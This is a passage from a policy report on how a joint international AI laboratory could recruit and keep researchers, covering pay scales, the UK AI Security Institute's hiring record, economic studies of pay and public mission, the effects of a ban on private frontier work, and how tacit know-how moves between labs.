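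Under secondment, a company would lend employees to the laboratory for a year or two and keep paying them, and their shares would continue to vest if the company agreed. Member states would not need to change the pay scale, but they might object if most of the seconded staff came from one country's companies. The main drawback would be a loss of independence. A researcher with $1 million in unvested shares would have a direct interest in the success of a company that the laboratory might compete with, buy from or regulate, and the company could recall its people when it needed them. The laboratory could keep seconded staff out of decisions on contracts and model releases, but it would then lose their advice where it might need it most. Permanent staff would also work beside people who earned several times as much.

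A contractor-operated laboratory would use the contractor's own pay scale, as the American nuclear weapons laboratories do. Member states would approve the contract and the budget rather than individual salaries, but the contractor's staff would normally pay income tax. To match the $176,000 that a P-5 takes home in Paris, a contractor in London would have to pay about $303,000. The extra $127,000 would go to the British treasury, so the other members would in effect subsidise Britain unless it refunded the tax. The officials overseeing the contract would probably earn less than the people they supervised, and the best of them might move to the contractor. The officials would also depend on the contractor for much of their information about the work.

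Prizes and royalties reward results instead of rank, so a treaty organisation can pay them outside its salary scale. If staff received a tenth of the laboratory's licence income, it would need $5 billion of that income a year to match share awards of $500,000 a year for 1,000 researchers. A laboratory that kept its models secret would have no licence income, so its members would have to fund prizes from their budgets. Members would also have to agree on who owned the inventions. Prizes can cause resentment, since hundreds of people may contribute to a model and a committee must decide whose work mattered most. Royalties would give staff a financial reason to favour an early release, which would weaken one of the arguments for a public laboratory.

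Finally, the laboratory could leave its own pay alone and contract the work to companies, as MacAskill proposes. The companies would include their researchers' salaries and shares in their prices. This would cause the least friction among the laboratory's own staff, but member states would have to accept that much of their money would go to a few firms, most of them American. It would also give up the most independence, because a laboratory without strong researchers of its own would struggle to judge whether a contractor's price was fair or its safety tests were sound. So the laboratory would still need to recruit some people who could get jobs at those companies, and it would have to make room for them on its pay scale.

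## Whether a public mission makes up for lower pay

Supporters of a joint laboratory argue that many good researchers would accept less money to work on safe AI for the public. Chatham House describes the hope that a CERN for AI would attract people who prefer projects of public benefit to commercial ones. It cites the computer scientist Holger Hoos, who imagines such a laboratory as a "beacon" for talent from around the world. The pay cut would be large, since a London researcher with an ordinary private package of salary and shares takes home more than twice as much as a P-5 on the UN scale in Paris.

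### The British institute's recruits

The best direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which pays most of its researchers no more than £145,000 and tests frontier models without building its own. It began in 2023 under the tech investor Ian Hogarth. In its second progress report, the institute, then called the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Hogarth wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission."

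Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. In June 2023 the total was three years, all from Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD that April to join the science ministry, DSIT. It reached 50 after 11 weeks, 150 by the end of October and 168 in January 2024. Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) counted 23 technical researchers by then, an average of about seven years' experience each, and aimed for 50 to 60 researchers by the end of the year. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number above 30 in May. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole staff at roughly 100, although AISI claims more than 100 technical staff alone.

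That is fast for a government department but slow compared with Anthropic, which has been adding about 200 people a month, equivalent to the institute's entire staff every two weeks.

AISI might have been able to hire more people, so its size is a poor measure of how many people would join. Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since the government had backed it with £360 million by May 2026 and promised another £120 million in October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In November, AISI's *Careers* page showed no open research posts. Yet The New York Times described recruitment as a challenge.

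The recruits include people the labs would have paid very well. Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on AGI governance, and Geoffrey Irving had run safety teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When Hogarth began hiring, a candidate told him he might find some good people but would probably never get someone like Irving. The New York Times reports that many of the staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars. Others were at the start of their careers. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads attempts to break models' safeguards, studied at Harvard and then chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

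Taking some public posts costs people more than the difference in pay. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after taking his public post, to avoid a conflict of interest. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and were discussing $900 billion by May 2026. If he sold at the earlier valuation, every $10,000 of shares would have been worth $2.25 million three years later, before allowing for dilution. A joint laboratory that asked recruits from private labs to sell their shares would impose the same kind of loss, especially on the experienced people it most wanted.

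The institute's record also covers a narrow set of skills. Leung worked on governance and Irving on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A joint laboratory would also need engineers who can keep a training run going on tens of thousands of chips. The institute has had much less reason to recruit those engineers, so its success does not show that a public mission would attract them.

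### How long they stay

Some of the staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", and the careers of its early leaders fit that description.

| Person | Came from | Joined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | A paused PhD | April 2023 | Left in August 2024, after 16 months |
| David Krueger | A university | Mid-2023 | Returned to academia after six months |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence, a non-profit | October 2023 | Gave up her post by February 2024 |
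| Jade Leung | OpenAI | October 2023 | Gave up her full-time post in September 2026, after three years |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | April 2024 | Left in 2026, after about two years |

UKTN (2024) reported Rajkumar's departure, and Hogarth announced Krueger's and Chowdhury's. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung stepped back for personal reasons and will continue to advise the institute.

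In February 2024 Hogarth invited researchers to apply if they would love to work with Leung, Irving and two Oxford professors, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal. By November 2026, three of those four had given up their posts. The institute has also had three directors. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within the ministry, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His successor, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete took over, according to UKTN (2026).

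None of these departures suggests that the mission had lost its appeal. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute was his favourite job so far and that he was leaving for family reasons. He planned to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start an alignment non-profit. Krueger returned to a university, and Leung took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. If they had left for higher pay, they would probably have gone to a frontier lab.

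The press usually doesn't report the departures of ordinary researchers, so these cases cannot be used to estimate turnover. They suggest that a public body can persuade senior people to come for two or three years, which is shorter than the usual four-year vesting schedule. That may be enough for an institute that tests other people's models. A laboratory that trains its own would have to replace its senior staff every few model generations, and would lose some of their knowledge each time.

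### What economists have measured

Economists have measured how much pay scientists will give up for work they prefer. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied biologists with doctorates and more than one job offer. He compared the offers made to the same person, because the ablest scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom, which would distort a comparison between people. Employers who let their scientists publish and take part in academic research offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less than employers who did not.

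If AI researchers would accept a similar discount of a quarter to work for the public, the London researcher who takes home $455,000, including shares, would accept about $341,000. A P-5 with a technical allowance like the British institute's would take home almost exactly that. The same discount on the $1.6 million average at OpenAI's British arm leaves $1.2 million, which no treaty organisation pays. On this evidence, mission and an allowance together could close the gap with an ordinary private offer, but not with the best ones.

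The comparison is rough because Stern studied a small sample from another field and measured the value of doing open science rather than of serving the public. A laboratory that kept its work secret would not offer the benefit for which his biologists gave up pay. Some people will accept far more than a 25% cut, since top researchers at the British institute take home about 74% less than the same London researcher. They are probably the people who care most about the mission, and the institute took three years to reach about 100 staff of all kinds.

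Higher pay might attract researchers who care mainly about money, whom a low salary would put off. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, found no sign of this in a recruitment drive for about 350 public jobs in poor Mexican municipalities. They randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests and were at least as inclined towards public service. People offered the higher salary were also more likely to accept. The results implied that a 10% rise in pay would increase the supply of recruits by about 20%.

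Distance and poor local conditions made candidates much less likely to accept, although higher pay partly made up for bad conditions. Location matters for AI researchers too. Irving moved back to the Bay Area, and in 2024 the institute announced a San Francisco office partly to recruit there. If a joint laboratory had a single site in Geneva or Singapore, many recruits would have to move their families as well as take a pay cut.

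Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, varied how a job was advertised without changing its salary. The Zambian government was recruiting community health workers in 48 districts. The posters stressed career prospects in the health service in half of the districts and helping the community in the other half. The career posters drew some less public-spirited applicants, but mainly among the weaker candidates, whom the selectors turned down. The people hired through the career posters were more able than those hired through the community posters and just as public-spirited. They made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight children in their areas fell by about a quarter.

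Experiments on this question have had mixed results. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found that when a charity in Uganda advertised a new community job with higher earnings, it attracted more applicants but discouraged the most socially motivated, who would have stayed longer and worked better. Applicants seem to have taken high pay as a sign that the job did less good. They had little else to judge it by because the job was new, as a joint laboratory would be.

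All these jobs paid a tiny fraction of what AI researchers earn, so the percentages may not apply to AI hiring. The Mexican and Zambian results are still evidence against using low pay to test commitment. A laboratory can instead pay well, advertise good careers and check candidates' motives at interview.

### What else researchers want

Private labs also recruit on mission. OpenAI's stated aim is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose. Anthropic uses its interview question about worthless shares to screen for people who share that purpose. A researcher who wants to work on safety can often do so without giving up a private lab's pay.

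A public body can offer freedom from commercial pressure. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving accepts that most people in the labs mean well but says market forces push them to put speed before caution. Safety work inside a lab also speeds up AI progress overall. He thought the arguments for doing it were often right but found them "uneasy to live in day to day", and he was relieved to move to work he felt sure was good.

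That motive would not automatically apply to a joint laboratory. If the laboratory trained frontier models in competition with private labs, it would speed up progress too, and a researcher like Irving would feel the same unease while earning less. He would have a stronger reason to join a monopoly developer that could go slowly. Irving also joined because few senior researchers were working close to policy, so one more would make a large difference. He added that it would be bad if everyone in technical safety made the same choice. A laboratory with a thousand researchers could not offer each of them the same chance to make a large difference.

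The Frontier AI Taskforce recognised in 2023 that prestige and the chance to learn, as well as money, draw people to the leading labs. The institute's careers page accordingly advertises ample compute, early access to several unreleased models and freedom from product pressure alongside the mission. However, companies do not tell the institute how they train their best models. Chatham House warns that a public body could be less attractive to work for if it is "behind the curve" on the most capable systems.

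When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most safety research belonged inside the companies because they had the models and the scale. After two years at the institute he called this "a bad take". He still thinks some work goes most smoothly in a company lab, including experiments that need full-scale training or complete access to the internals of the newest models. A joint laboratory with its own frontier model could offer that work outside a company, which the British institute can't. But it would have to recruit researchers to build the model before it could use the model to attract them, so its first few senior hires would matter a great deal. The institute used Irving's name to attract others.

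Non-profits compete for the same people. METR pays higher salaries than the British institute, so its staff give up less. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI, features Irving on its website, where *Geoffrey Irving* gives the British institute as his affiliation. Bengio also sits on the institute's advisory board. The overlap suggests that fairly few senior people will leave a lab for safety work. A joint laboratory might fill many of its posts from these organisations, and safety research as a whole would then gain less than the laboratory did.

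Resignations and open letters by lab staff are weaker evidence that people want such jobs. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 was a policy demand, which people could sign without wanting to work for a government. People who resign over safety may also move to another company. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, quit in May 2024, publicly complaining that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic the same month.

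### Whose mission it is

A public mission attracts only people who trust the governments behind it. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the institute's researchers work with national security agencies and keep much of their research private. Some researchers would welcome this, but others would refuse to take part.

MacAskill argues in the Forethought note that an international project would have an advantage in recruiting over a purely American one. He expects foreign researchers to grow nervous about helping to build AGI if it would leave the United States wholly dominant. He also thinks the best American researchers might be reluctant to work on their own government's project, and that international control would make them more willing to join and accept strict security. He gives no survey or hiring data for either claim.

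The claims are plausible, and the British institute supports them a little, since Davies is an American who chose to work for a foreign government. It is less clear how much MacAskill's own design would reassure people. The United States could carry ordinary votes alone but would need other founders' support to release a model or change the aims built into it, which should matter to someone worried about American dominance. But a researcher from India or China would not find their country among the nine founders. MacAskill concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible one.

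His comparison is also with a national government project, and a project can recruit better than that and still lose to private labs. His plan avoids much of the difficulty because researchers would keep their present employers, so the mission would only have to persuade them to stay when their company took on the work. A laboratory that hired its own staff would also have to persuade them to give up their private-sector pay package. The same note lists a harsher way for other countries to influence where researchers work, which is to threaten to ban their citizens from working on AI projects based in the United States.

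## How a ban on private frontier work would change researchers' choices

A joint laboratory that competes with private companies has to persuade researchers to turn down frontier jobs elsewhere. If states banned private frontier work, the laboratory would only need to make a better offer than the best job that was still legal. Hausenloy and colleagues make a version of this argument when they expect MAGIC's exclusive resources to attract top researchers, since anyone who wanted to work on frontier models would have nowhere else to go.

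### How much of the pay gap would close

A researcher will accept the laboratory's offer if the pay, plus whatever the work itself is worth to them, at least equals the value of their best alternative. A ban would eliminate frontier jobs at private labs as an alternative. It would also make the laboratory's work more attractive, because no other employer could offer it.

The London researcher with an ordinary private package of £250,000 in salary and $500,000 a year in shares takes home about $455,000 a year. That is $279,000 more than a P-5 on the UN scale in Paris, who takes home $176,000. Nobody knows what AI researchers would earn after a ban, so the table uses four assumptions about the best job still open to them. The first three start from the London package.

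| Best legal job after the ban | Take-home pay | Remaining gap | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance or AI products, matching the old package | $455,000 | $279,000 | None |
| AI products, same salary and half the shares | $323,000 | $147,000 | 47% |
| AI products, same salary and no shares | $190,000 | $14,000 | 95% |
| University, on £100,000 | $90,000 | None | All |

The effect is larger for people on higher pay. The average employee of OpenAI's British arm takes home about $1.6 million, or $1.4 million more than the P-5. If that person's best legal alternative was the job with half the shares, the ban would close 90% of the gap. The $147,000 left is the same as for the ordinary researcher, because neither could still get the old package. So the argument is strongest for the people a treaty organisation is least able to hire today, although the most sought-after researchers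 would probably also get the best offers from the remaining employers.

Ordinary UN pay would still be too low in the middle case. A researcher who would give up a quarter of their pay for the work, as Stern's biologists did, would need an offer of about $242,000 to turn down the job with half the shares. A P-5 with a technical allowance like the one at the British institute would take home about $340,000, which is more than that job pays, so the researcher would not have to take a pay cut for the mission. Even with a ban, a treaty organisation would need to pay more than ordinary UN rates, but the ban could make the amount affordable.

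### The employers that would remain

How much other employers would offer researchers depends on what the ban covers. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to leave most current AI development unaffected, including narrow systems for medical imaging and fraud detection. Companies that make these systems would still need people who can train neural networks, as would a company that stopped training frontier models but kept selling and adapting its existing ones.

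*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tighter ban. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took, and require approval for any above 10²². It would also outlaw research into algorithms that could bring superintelligence closer. The agreement does not include a joint laboratory, but if states set one up alongside the research ban, a specialist in training algorithms would have almost no other legal employer. Under a limit on compute alone, companies would have a strong reason to hire that specialist, because better algorithms would let them do more within the limit.

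A ban would also put many people on the job market at once. OpenAI and Anthropic have about 9,000 employees between them, and a laboratory with 1,000 researchers could hire only some of their technical staff. Others would apply to narrow AI companies and banks, which could then offer lower salaries, including to the people the laboratory wanted.

### Evidence from non-compete rules

A non-compete clause bars employees from working for a competitor after they leave, typically for one or two years. It reduces the number of jobs in which they can use their skills, and a ban on private frontier work would do the same on a larger scale.

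Michigan outlawed non-compete clauses in 1905. In March 1985 the legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while reforming antitrust law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, treated the repeal as a natural experiment. They used patents to follow 98,468 inventors in Michigan and ten other states that still refused to enforce non-competes, and recorded a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. In this early draft, Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to change jobs, relative to inventors in the other states. Marx and Fleming's later review, *Non-compete Agreements*, puts the fall at 8.1%, and this is the safer figure to use.

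Inventors with highly specialised skills were twice as likely to stay with their employer after the change. A C++ programmer can move to another industry without breaking a non-compete, but most of the jobs open to a speech recognition scientist are with competitors. A ban would similarly hurt specialists in training frontier models more than general software engineers, and a joint laboratory would need both.

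Marx also interviewed 52 inventors in speech recognition. A quarter of those who signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the field, and they reported lower pay, fading skills and lost professional contacts. None of them had been sued. This supports the assumption that specialists' next best jobs pay less. The Michigan study cannot show how many researchers would join a joint laboratory, because its inventors could keep their jobs, while a ban would eliminate the researchers' current jobs.

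### Why a sole employer might underpay

An employer with no rivals has a reason to keep pay low, because raising it to attract a few more recruits normally means giving the same rise to everyone it already employs.

Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers at $200,000 each, and a 10% rise in pay brings in 20% more people, as in the Mexican recruitment experiment. Raising pay to $220,000 would attract another 200 researchers and increase the wage bill from $200 million to $264 million. Each new researcher would cost the laboratory $320,000 but receive only $220,000. In the standard economic model, the employer stops hiring when this cost exceeds the value of the extra work, which sets pay at

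pay = value of the work × e ÷ (1 + e),

where e is the percentage increase in recruits for each 1% increase in pay. In this example e is 2, so researchers would earn two-thirds of what their work was worth to the laboratory. Nobody has measured e for frontier AI researchers, and it would be higher if narrow AI companies made strong competing offers. A treaty body does not seek profit, but finance ministries would still gain from keeping its wage bill down.

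Studies of non-competes suggest that employers use this kind of power. Garmaise, whose research Marx and Fleming review, found that executives earned less, received smaller raises and moved less often in states that enforced non-competes more strictly. Lipsitz and Starr (2020) found in *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Non-Compete Agreements* that after Oregon banned non-competes for low-wage workers, those workers' wages rose and they changed jobs more often.

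Some of the harm from underpaying researchers appears later. Garmaise found that where noncompete agreements were strictly enforced, executives invested less in their own skills and companies spent less on research and development. Students might likewise avoid a field with a single employer.

Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal would reduce researchers' options further, since MAGIC's staff would sign non-competes barring them from similar AI projects after they left. Recruits would have to consider the loss of later jobs in the field as well as their current salary, and could reasonably ask for more money to join. The founders could partly compensate for this by paying former staff while the restriction lasted and by writing a minimum salary into the treaty.

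### Moving abroad or leaving the field

Researchers could also move to a country outside the treaty. Non-competes have caused similar moves between US states. Marx and Fleming report that inventors moved on balance from states that enforce the clauses to states that do not, and that more of them left Michigan after 1985. The most productive inventors were especially likely to leave. The result held when Marx and Fleming excluded moves to California. It did not appear among people who moved to another state but kept the same employer, since a non-compete would not affect them.

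Moving to another American city is much easier than moving to a country under sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to bring in nearly every other country, which would leave researchers few places to go. Under MacAskill's plan, China might not join, in which case researchers could move there and work for its large AI companies.

Soviet weapons scientists provide the best evidence on how experts behave when their field loses its funding. Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Western governments feared that the scientists would sell their knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so these governments funded civilian research and jobs for them, partly through a science centre in Moscow.

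Deborah Yarsike Ball of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a "rogue" state (Ball and Gerber 2005, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*). *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, lists the countries as Iran, Iraq, Syria and North Korea. Among scientists with Western grants, 12% would consider such a move, compared with 25% of those without. Scientists who had worked on weapons were no more willing than others.

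The halving is weaker evidence that the grants worked than it looks. The programme that gave many of the grants also paid for the survey, and scientists who won Western money may have been less inclined to work for a hostile state anyway. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused the researchers access to its institutes. Saying one would consider a job is also much easier than taking it.

*Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that few Russian weapons specialists had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Many leading scientists took good posts in the United States and Europe, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2002). The record for biological weapons is less reassuring. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that about 300 scientists from the Soviet programme emigrated and that no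 one knows how many went to countries of concern. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of one of the programme's institutes, wrote that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992, when he was desperate for work.

A joint laboratory would lose potential recruits if researchers left the field, and breakout would become more likely if they joined a forbidden project. The National Academies warned that even one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could do damage. Experts can also pass on what they know without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe how Russian institutions trained foreign specialists at home, including Iranian students in a St Petersburg programme that the government closed in 1998. An AI researcher could advise a foreign team online.

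Treaty members could offer grants to researchers whom the laboratory did not hire. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, studied grants that financier George Soros gave to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists. She compared people just above and just below the eligibility cut-off, who were otherwise much alike. The grants more than doubled publications and made recipients more likely to stay in science. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $200,000 a year each would cost $1 billion, which is little compared with the cost of frontier training runs. But grants also preserve the skills a forbidden project would need. A critic quoted by the Lincoln Daily News (2011) similarly complained that Western aid to Russia had supported the weapons institutes themselves.

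The Soviet scientists were also far poorer than AI researchers would be. According to PONARS Eurasia, staff at one Russian nuclear centre went unpaid for more than five months in 1996, and its director killed himself. Ganguli attributes the large effect of the Soros grants partly to how little other money there was. AI researchers would have less need to work for a hostile state, but they could also afford to refuse the joint laboratory. When the Microsoft executive Vic Gundotra left for Google, he stayed out of work for a year rather than contest his non-compete. A researcher with several million dollars could wait much longer to see whether the ban lasted, without taking even their next best job, which might pay $190,000.

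### The loss of share value

A ban would reduce the value of companies whose shares make up much of their researchers' wealth. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The companies could still sell existing models, so their shares might keep some value. If a ban halved the value of OpenAI, a researcher whose grant was worth $2.9 million would lose about $1.45 million, or $770,000 after tax, which is more than four years of a P-5's take-home pay in Paris.

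The fall in share value would also make it cheaper to leave. After one year of a four-year vesting schedule, the researcher would give up unvested shares worth $1.1 million instead of $2.2 million. A joint laboratory would find it easier to recruit such researchers after the ban, but they would have a strong financial reason to oppose the treaty beforehand.

Governments could offer compensation, but it would be expensive. Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion in September 2026, so halving the company's value would cost them roughly $60 billion. Fully compensating them would take more than the €30–35 billion that the International Center for Future Generations wants for a European laboratory over three years. MacAskill's plan would soften the loss by giving companies contracts and letting companies and individuals buy equity in the project. Bostrom designed open global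 investment partly to reduce the risk of expropriation, and under his plan employees would keep their shares in a working company.

Employees who own shares in a lab do not always oppose limits on it. Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But even if all the signers had worked at those two companies, they would have been only about one in seven of the staff there. The signers also asked for the ability to slow down, which would let their employers stay in business, whereas a monopoly developer would take away their employers' frontier business.

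## Moving teams and unwritten know-how into a joint laboratory

Even if a ban helped it recruit excellent people, a joint laboratory could still take years to build a frontier model, because much of what a frontier lab can do depends on its staff's tacit knowledge. AI companies publish papers, and some release their models' code and weights for anyone to run and adjust. But they usually don't disclose the training data, the failed experiments or the reasons for many small choices. Companies keep some of this secret on purpose, and a joint laboratory could in principle buy those secrets. The rest isn't written down, because the staff may not know which of their habits matter.

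### Lasers, bombs and star analysts

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied physicists trying to copy a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. By the summer of 1971 he had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. It was a small project, since the equipment cost at most about £2,000 and a physicist who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. The inventors published articles and welcomed visitors, yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had hired someone from it. Four of the twelve transfers he traced involved a person moving for a long period.

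In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains one reason for the failures. The lead between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and copied it. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for their lasers to work.

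The experts did not always know what mattered either. One laboratory gave another the equations for the shape of the electrodes and led it to believe that the shape had to be very precise. The second laboratory could not make them. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order*, quoted on the web page *Collins*, adds that nobody succeeded with the help of a "middle man" who had not built a laser. For a joint laboratory, this suggests that a former executive or policy adviser from a frontier lab would be a poor substitute for someone who has run the training.

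Nuclear weapons designers had written down far more of their knowledge. In *Knowing Machines*, Donald MacKenzie reports on interviews he and Graham Spinardi held with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines and the fastest computers in the world, but they still relied on experienced colleagues to judge which results to trust. They thought a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it. A new designer with a background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One designer tried to write a classified textbook but could not.

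Copying an atomic bomb was also slow. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Missing know-how accounts for only part of that time, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country the war had wrecked.

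The United States set up the Livermore laboratory in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that its designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, yet their first two tests failed. Inexperience was not the only cause, because they were also trying out new designs and materials. Dennis concludes that a lack of know-how is unlikely to stop a weapons programme but makes it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. The Nth Country Experiment fits this view. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore asked three physicists who knew little about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. But they did not have to build the bomb, and those who copied earlier bombs lost much of their time at that stage.

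These cases show that know-how moves with people, but not how much of it one person can take. Groysberg and Nanda studied this question among star analysts at investment banks between 1988 and 1996. In the published version of the study, *Can They Take It With Them?*, analysts who changed employer performed worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was greatest for those who moved alone or to a weaker firm. Analysts who moved between equally strong firms recovered after two years, and those who moved to a stronger firm or took teammates with them showed no significant decline.

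A new joint laboratory would at first be a weaker employer in this sense, since it would have less equipment, software and experience than the companies its recruits had left. The recruits would also have to start something from nothing. In *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues*, which also covers analysts, stars hired to start new activities did worse in both the short and the long term, though moving with colleagues preserved some of their performance. Stars hired to strengthen existing work did worse only in the short term.

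The comparison has limits. Analysts choose when to move, and some may leave because they expect to do worse. Banks may also hire whole teams only when the teams are unusually good. The effect probably varies by job, as a study of American football players found. Punters, whose kicks depend almost entirely on their own skill, changed teams more than twice as often as wide receivers, who depend on teammates' throws, according to MIT ILP's *Star Power*. The receivers who moved caught fewer passes afterwards. An AI researcher who invents algorithms may be more like a punter, while an engineer who keeps a training run going on thousands of chips relies on a team and its software.

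### How long new labs have taken

Four companies give a rough measure of how fast a new or rebuilt AI lab can approach the frontier. The table shows the months from each lab's founding or reorganisation to its first model that the company or outside rankings placed close to the best of the time. For Meta, it shows the months to the rebuilt lab's first release.

| Lab | Team at the start | Money | Model | Months |
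|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's rebuilt lab, June 2025 | An existing AI division plus recruits from rivals, more than 20 of them from OpenAI | $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, plus the recruits' pay | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 |
| Mistral, April 2023 | Three founders from Google DeepMind and Meta | About €490 million raised by the end of 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 |
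| DeepSeek, July 2023 | Researchers from a Chinese hedge fund; fewer than 200 staff by 2025 | The fund's own money, total undisclosed | R1, January 2025 | 18 |
| xAI, March 2023 | Twelve founders, including Elon Musk | About $12 billion raised by the end of 2024 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 |

"Close to the frontier" means something different for each lab. Mistral claimed that its model ranked second to GPT-4 among models sold through an API, but GPT-4 was almost a year old by then. Grok 3 led a public ranking based on users' votes when it was released. Meta's nine months measure how long its rebuilt lab took to release a model, not how good the model was. Meta also already had chips, data and thousands of staff.

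Money does not explain the order. xAI raised more than twenty times as much as Mistral and took more than twice as long, though it faced later, much stronger rivals and had to build its own data centre. DeepSeek is the most encouraging case for a joint laboratory because it hired mostly from Chinese universities instead of the leading American labs, which suggests that capable people can rebuild much of the know-how from published work and their own experiments. However, DeepSeek's parent fund had been using machine learning for years and had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before American export controls took effect. The widely quoted $5.6 million cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model covers only the final run and excludes earlier research, according to the company's technical report.

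A joint laboratory that performed like these four would need between nine months and two years once it had its team, money and chips. The four are the survivors of a larger group, so the typical new lab is probably slower.

Investors have since funded many more attempts. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that The Economist counted 29 "neolabs", new companies that put research ahead of early products, founded over two years. They had $23 billion between them, an average of about $800 million each. Fewer than 35%, or at most ten, had released anything commercial. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It has raised $8 billion and says that safe superintelligence will be its only product. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion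 and sells a tool for customising models.

Some of these labs have raised money on little more than their founders' reputations. Flapping Airplanes, which 25-year-old Ben Spector started while he was a doctoral student, raised $180 million in January 2026 with no product and no idea for one, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. By October it had raised another $1 billion and still had nothing on sale, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*.

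Whole teams are leaving the large labs too. In September, former Google DeepMind researchers who had built "world models", which simulate an environment, were seeking up to $700 million for a start-up called Emulate (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, has raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop and hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. That is about $28 million per employee.

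These companies are too young to show whether a small, well-funded team can still reach the frontier, and many are not trying to match today's largest models. But they make it harder for a joint laboratory to recruit teams, because a group that wants to leave a large lab together can now raise hundreds of millions of dollars, keep shares in the new company and choose its own research.

### Hiring people one by one

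The simplest way to bring know-how into a joint laboratory is to recruit individuals, as the British institute has done. Recruits choose to move, so staff consent is not a problem, but they can bring only what they remember. Their old employer keeps the code, weights, training data and records of past experiments, which the new team has to rebuild before it can work at the frontier.

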